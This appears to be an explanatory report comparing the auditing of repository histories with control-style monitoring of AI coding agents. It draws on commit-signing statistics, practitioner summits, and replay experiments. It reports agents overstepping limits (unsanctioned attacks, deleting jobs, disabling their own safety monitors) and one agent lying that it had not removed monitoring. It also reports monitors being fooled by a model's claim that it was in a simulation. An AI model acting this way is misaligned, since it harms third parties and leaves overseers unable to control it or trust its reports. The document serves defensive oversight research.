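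Researchers can measure frequency in simulations, where they know how many attempts there were. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 when given simulated security challenges. Such a comparison can show whether a new model is more prone to these attacks than an older one under the same conditions, but it can't provide a base rate for ordinary coding work, because the models had been asked to attack something and were run with their misuse filters off.

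In August AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. But AISI detected its own case because it was monitoring the machine that the agent ran on. A maintainer who receives a pull request from a stranger's agent can't monitor that agent's machine. Demir argued with one such agent at length and thought it was a person.

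## What a history leaves out, compared with watching the agent at work

Demir could not have learned from the commits that an AI agent was behind both accounts. Git copies an author's name and email address from settings on the committer's computer without checking either, and GitHub credits the commit to whichever account uses that address. Commits also don't record what a contributor intended, or what an agent tried before it committed. Companies that run agents can learn more by watching them work, but these companies also miss things.

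### Names and signatures

Developers can show that a commit came from them by signing it cryptographically. GitHub checks the signature against a key registered to the developer's account and, if they match, adds a "Verified" badge. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma, Kancherla and colleagues, 2025) measures how common signing is in 60 popular projects, 15 from each of four fields. The study excluded small or mostly inactive projects and collected 869,437 commits made between April 2020 and December 2024.

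A third of these commits had valid signatures, but most of those came from bots or from GitHub's website, which automatically signs commits made there. Sharma and colleagues removed both groups to see how often developers signed commits themselves. Developers had signed 9.65% of the remaining 399,520 commits.

| Field | Commits signed | Contributors with at least one signed commit |
|---|---|---|
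| Machine learning | 2.6% | 82 of 1,723 (4.8%) |
| Databases | 6.0% | 160 of 2,504 (6.4%) |
| Web development | 12.8% | 134 of 1,255 (10.7%) |
| Security | 28.4% | 173 of 936 (18.5%) |

The badge for a valid signature is easy to misread. React, a popular toolkit for building web pages, had 4,320 commits with valid signatures, but developers had signed only two of them themselves. On most of the others, the badge probably shows only that somebody merged the change through GitHub's website, which is weaker evidence of who wrote it than a developer's own signature.

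Signing became more common after GitHub introduced the badges in April 2021, but in three of the four fields it declined after early 2023. Sharma and colleagues suspect that many developers don't know about signing or find it too much trouble, since it takes several technical steps and a separate key for each computer. Their figures are approximate because they looked for bots only among each project's most active accounts, so they could have missed others, and they had no access to commits that a project had squashed into one before merging.

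A detector that compares an author's new work with their earlier work must rely on an unverified name for about nine in ten of the commits that developers made themselves. The name is presumably nearly always right, because few people have a reason to fake one, but the exceptions include the attacks an auditor would most want to find, such as the one on PHP.

The study ends before most of the agents' public work began, so it doesn't show how often agents sign their commits. GitHub's cloud agent has signed every commit since April 2026, so an auditor can now be more certain of the source of its commits than of a typical developer's. Other agents' commits are harder to trace. Only the committer can sign a commit, so a signature doesn't prove that a co-author named in the message contributed to it. If a developer's computer signs commits automatically, it may also sign an agent's commits made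 on that computer under the developer's name.

Even a valid signature only connects a commit to an account. JiaT75 could have signed every commit to XZ Utils without revealing who was using the account, and the same is true of the agent that called itself Kai Gritun.

### What the contributor intended

Practitioners who deal with malicious commits don't claim they can read intent from them. The Secure Software Supply Chain Center, a research group funded by the US National Science Foundation, has held private meetings where practitioners discuss such problems. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) summarises a September 2024 meeting of 12 practitioners from nine companies. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) summarises a March 2025 meeting of 18 practitioners from 17 organisations.

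Participants voted beforehand to choose six topics for each meeting, and malicious commits were among them both times. A researcher opened each discussion with prepared questions while colleagues took notes. The meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they heard but not reveal who said it or who was there. The rule makes it easier for participants to admit their employers' weaknesses, but it also means readers usually can't tell whether one person or most participants held a view. The summaries are therefore better evidence of what worries practitioners than of how common any problem is.

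Nobody at the 2024 meeting knew of a reliable automated way to detect malicious commits. One participant compared the task to the halting problem, in which no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. The comparison is a good reason not to expect a perfect detector, but an imperfect one could still be useful.

The participants fell back on human review, which they also considered error-prone. A commit can look harmless by itself and do damage only in combination with others. Asking several people to approve each change doesn't work in a project with one or two active maintainers. Reputation is a weak signal because newcomers have none, and someone else can take over a trustworthy developer's account. The participants concluded that projects can't deal with malicious commits by analysing commits alone.

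In 2025 the participants said that intent can only be inferred from what a commit does. Bugs and sabotage can do the same damage, so a commit's effect often doesn't reveal whether the damage was deliberate, as with the online shop's tax fix.

One participant argued that a single commit shows only one point in time, and that all of a user's commits together reveal more about what the user is trying to do. Ten loosened checks from the same contributor would be much harder to explain as accidents than one would. But JiaT75's commits over two years mostly looked like the work of a helpful volunteer. An agent's record may also combine the work of several models and users.

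Several participants treated every commit as possibly malicious, whoever wrote it. Another warned that build scripts, the files that turn source code into a finished program, are a place "where everyone has blind spots". Some common tools for tracing how code runs don't work on these scripts. The XZ attacker altered them, but the malicious version was in the release files people downloaded, not in the repository, so an auditor reading the commits would not have found it.

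### Replaying an agent's decision

Investigators who have an AI agent's transcript and the model can replay a decision with added information, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with Mythos 5. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company during a security test because the company had nearly the same name as the test's fictional target. The table shows how often the model acted against the real company in the replays.

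| Information added to the transcript | Replays with action against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator not to access it | 0% |

Most of what the model still did after the notice was reading, such as browsing public pages. The results suggest that the model knew the company was real but assumed it had permission. That is reckless but different from intending harm, and the damage alone wouldn't have shown which it was.

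Reading a transcript without such experiments can be misleading. In July 2026, Anthropic said that its models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The models had often written this themselves. After the replays and other tests, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote.

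### What happened before the commit

A transcript can contain the agent's commands, their output, its failed attempts and its written reasoning, almost none of which reaches the commit. An incident at OpenAI shows what this adds. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October 2026 an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), someone had earlier told the agent not to send messages while it searched Slack, a workplace chat program, and it thought this also applied to alerts to the security team.

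An auditor who saw only the changed setting might well have suspected sabotage. The transcript makes it much more plausible that the agent badly misread an instruction, though that doesn't excuse the agent.

In the other case, which OpenAI discovered three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent was copying code from another project and removed the monitoring so that the result would match the original. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitoring. An auditor who had only the conversation might have believed this. The changed code is better evidence in this case, because comparing the two versions shows that the agent's statement is false.

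Transcripts can also count in an agent's favour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a security test after accidentally making its own task impossible. According to Anthropic, it had first tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried seven more times. Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the others largely for that reason. An investigator looking only at the affected system would have found the break-in and stolen passwords, but not the attempts to give up.

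Evidence from watching an agent at work exists only if somebody keeps it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's own account, describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started several helpers, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this without a record.

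Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. The Stack quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is often shorter than a monitor needs, and more often empty or nearly empty. OpenAI links this to the model's growing ability to do tasks without first working through them in words. The transcript would still contain the commands and their results, but an auditor would have less evidence of why the agent ran them.

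### Watching the agent instead

Control-style oversight means limiting and watching an AI system in case it is working against its users. In practice, companies combine it with ordinary security measures and monitoring for mistakes. Control-style oversight differs from auditing a history in several ways.

| | Auditing a history | Control-style oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Committed code, messages and reviews | Commands, output, failed attempts and any written reasoning |
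| Timing | Usually after a merge, sometimes before | Before, during or after an action |
| Usual assumption about the contributor | Ordinary, with rare exceptions | Possibly hostile |
| Who can do it | Anyone, if the project is public | Whoever runs the agent, and outsiders they admit |

Monitoring systems differ in how quickly they intervene. In August 2026 Anthropic described a new classifier for its model tests that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* documents a service for customers' agents that reads an agent's reasoning and actions separately from the work and can stop the conversation. The agent may already have finished the action, though, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. OpenAI therefore advises customers to have a person approve actions with serious consequences.

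Before the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts after the tests ended. AISI acknowledges that live monitoring, which it has since introduced, could have flagged or blocked the agent behind the myNetwork attack sooner.

Speed matters most when an agent can do harm without committing anything, for example by deleting jobs or emailing strangers. An audit of the repository would find no trace of this harm, however soon it took place. There is usually more time to catch harmful code, because it can't affect users until somebody merges and releases it. Checking the pull request may be early enough, and several of the detectors tested on planted backdoors can run at that stage.

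Companies that can watch their agents at work still check the code. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists monitoring of pull requests alongside monitoring of coding sessions, and by August the company was also automatically reviewing changes to its infrastructure code before merging them. Checking the code is worthwhile even if the session monitor is good, because a code reviewer doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it was doing.

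Assuming that any agent might be hostile avoids the mistake that let JiaT75 through, which was to treat a good record as evidence of good intentions. But it also stops harmless agents. Anthropic leaves two of its filters off in security tests because they would flag too much of the work. OpenAI warns that an alert from its monitor doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed anyone. If sabotage is rare, most alarms about it will be false, whether the detector reads commits or transcripts.

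Transcripts have a clearer advantage for common misconduct. In a study of 8,600 coding sessions, researchers could count cases where an agent claimed to have run tests it never ran, because the log showed which commands it had used.

### Tests of the monitors

Anthropic tested several monitors on three of its own incidents, all from security tests in which a misconfiguration had left internet access open. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In another, an internal research model broke into accounts unrelated to its test. In the third, Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the similar name. The table gives the results for an automatic filter in Claude Code that checks each action before it runs, and for a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards.

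| Model in the incident | Actions the filter would have blocked | Result from the later monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed (flagged about 1% of actions) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught (flagged about 50% of actions during the attack) |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught, but probably only because the model remarked on the harm |

The later monitor missed the incident that Anthropic considers the most serious. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Removing the model's reasoning and leaving only the instructions, actions and results raised the share of this incident's actions that the monitor flagged from 1% to about 50%. Melo and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that review pull requests, whose verdicts changed with the author's description of the pull request.

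Anthropic's new blocking classifier reliably caught these behaviours, but the company built it after the incidents to stop that sort of behaviour. The search that found JiaT75 similarly used criteria drawn from JiaT75's own record. Neither has yet been shown to work on cases its designers hadn't seen.

None of this shows how well the monitors would work against an opponent who studies them and adapts. Anthropic has some evidence from a few trials in which it let Mythos 5 continue after the filter blocked an action. The model often tried a similar action, and the filter blocked it again. 4o4-ai's *Red-teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems* summarises a more deliberate test. A specialist from METR, which independently evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

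Detectors for repository histories have had even less testing of this kind, and most have been tested only against attackers who didn't know about them. Lily is the main exception, and its detection rate on commits fell from 90% to 54% under one adversarial condition.

An agent with enough access can also change the monitoring software. OpenAI has seen several other cases of agents launching programs with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times. If the monitoring settings are in a repository, an auditor could notice a change to them in its history even after the monitor had stopped working.

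### Complete records and outside access

An auditor of transcripts needs to know where all the relevant ones are. Anthropic's July search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a relevant set because the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent for the search. A better judge of misconduct would not have helped, because it would not have received those transcripts.

The second, much larger search also covered training runs, tests unrelated to security, and the logs of helper agents. Staff had found the overlooked set while gathering material for an outside review by METR, before the review began.

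An auditor can much more easily confirm that they have a repository's whole history than that they have a complete record of the agent at work. A full copy of the repository contains every commit on the main branch, so the auditor can tell when they have read them all. The copy will still lack some things, such as rejected proposals and the individual commits that the project squashed together, but the auditor knows to expect those gaps.

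Auditors can also search old commits again whenever somebody builds a better detector. A language model can do this cheaply, as in the MalTotal scan, whereas Lily would need months for one large project. Companies can search old transcripts again too, as Anthropic did, if they kept them.

The main advantage of a public history for outsiders is that they can read it without permission. Nealon could search the records of 20 projects for people who resembled JiaT75, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the search. Outsiders who want to investigate agents inside a company need its cooperation. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact the published report, although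 METR says that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions.

Access to confidential company information can support findings that no public repository could. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, based partly on confidential information about how the companies used them. The study concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without anyone's knowledge, at least on a small scale. But the investigators depended on the companies for access, and other researchers can't check the same records.

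The openness of repository histories is an advantage only for public projects. Much of the code that agents write for companies goes into private repositories, where outsiders need permission to read the history.
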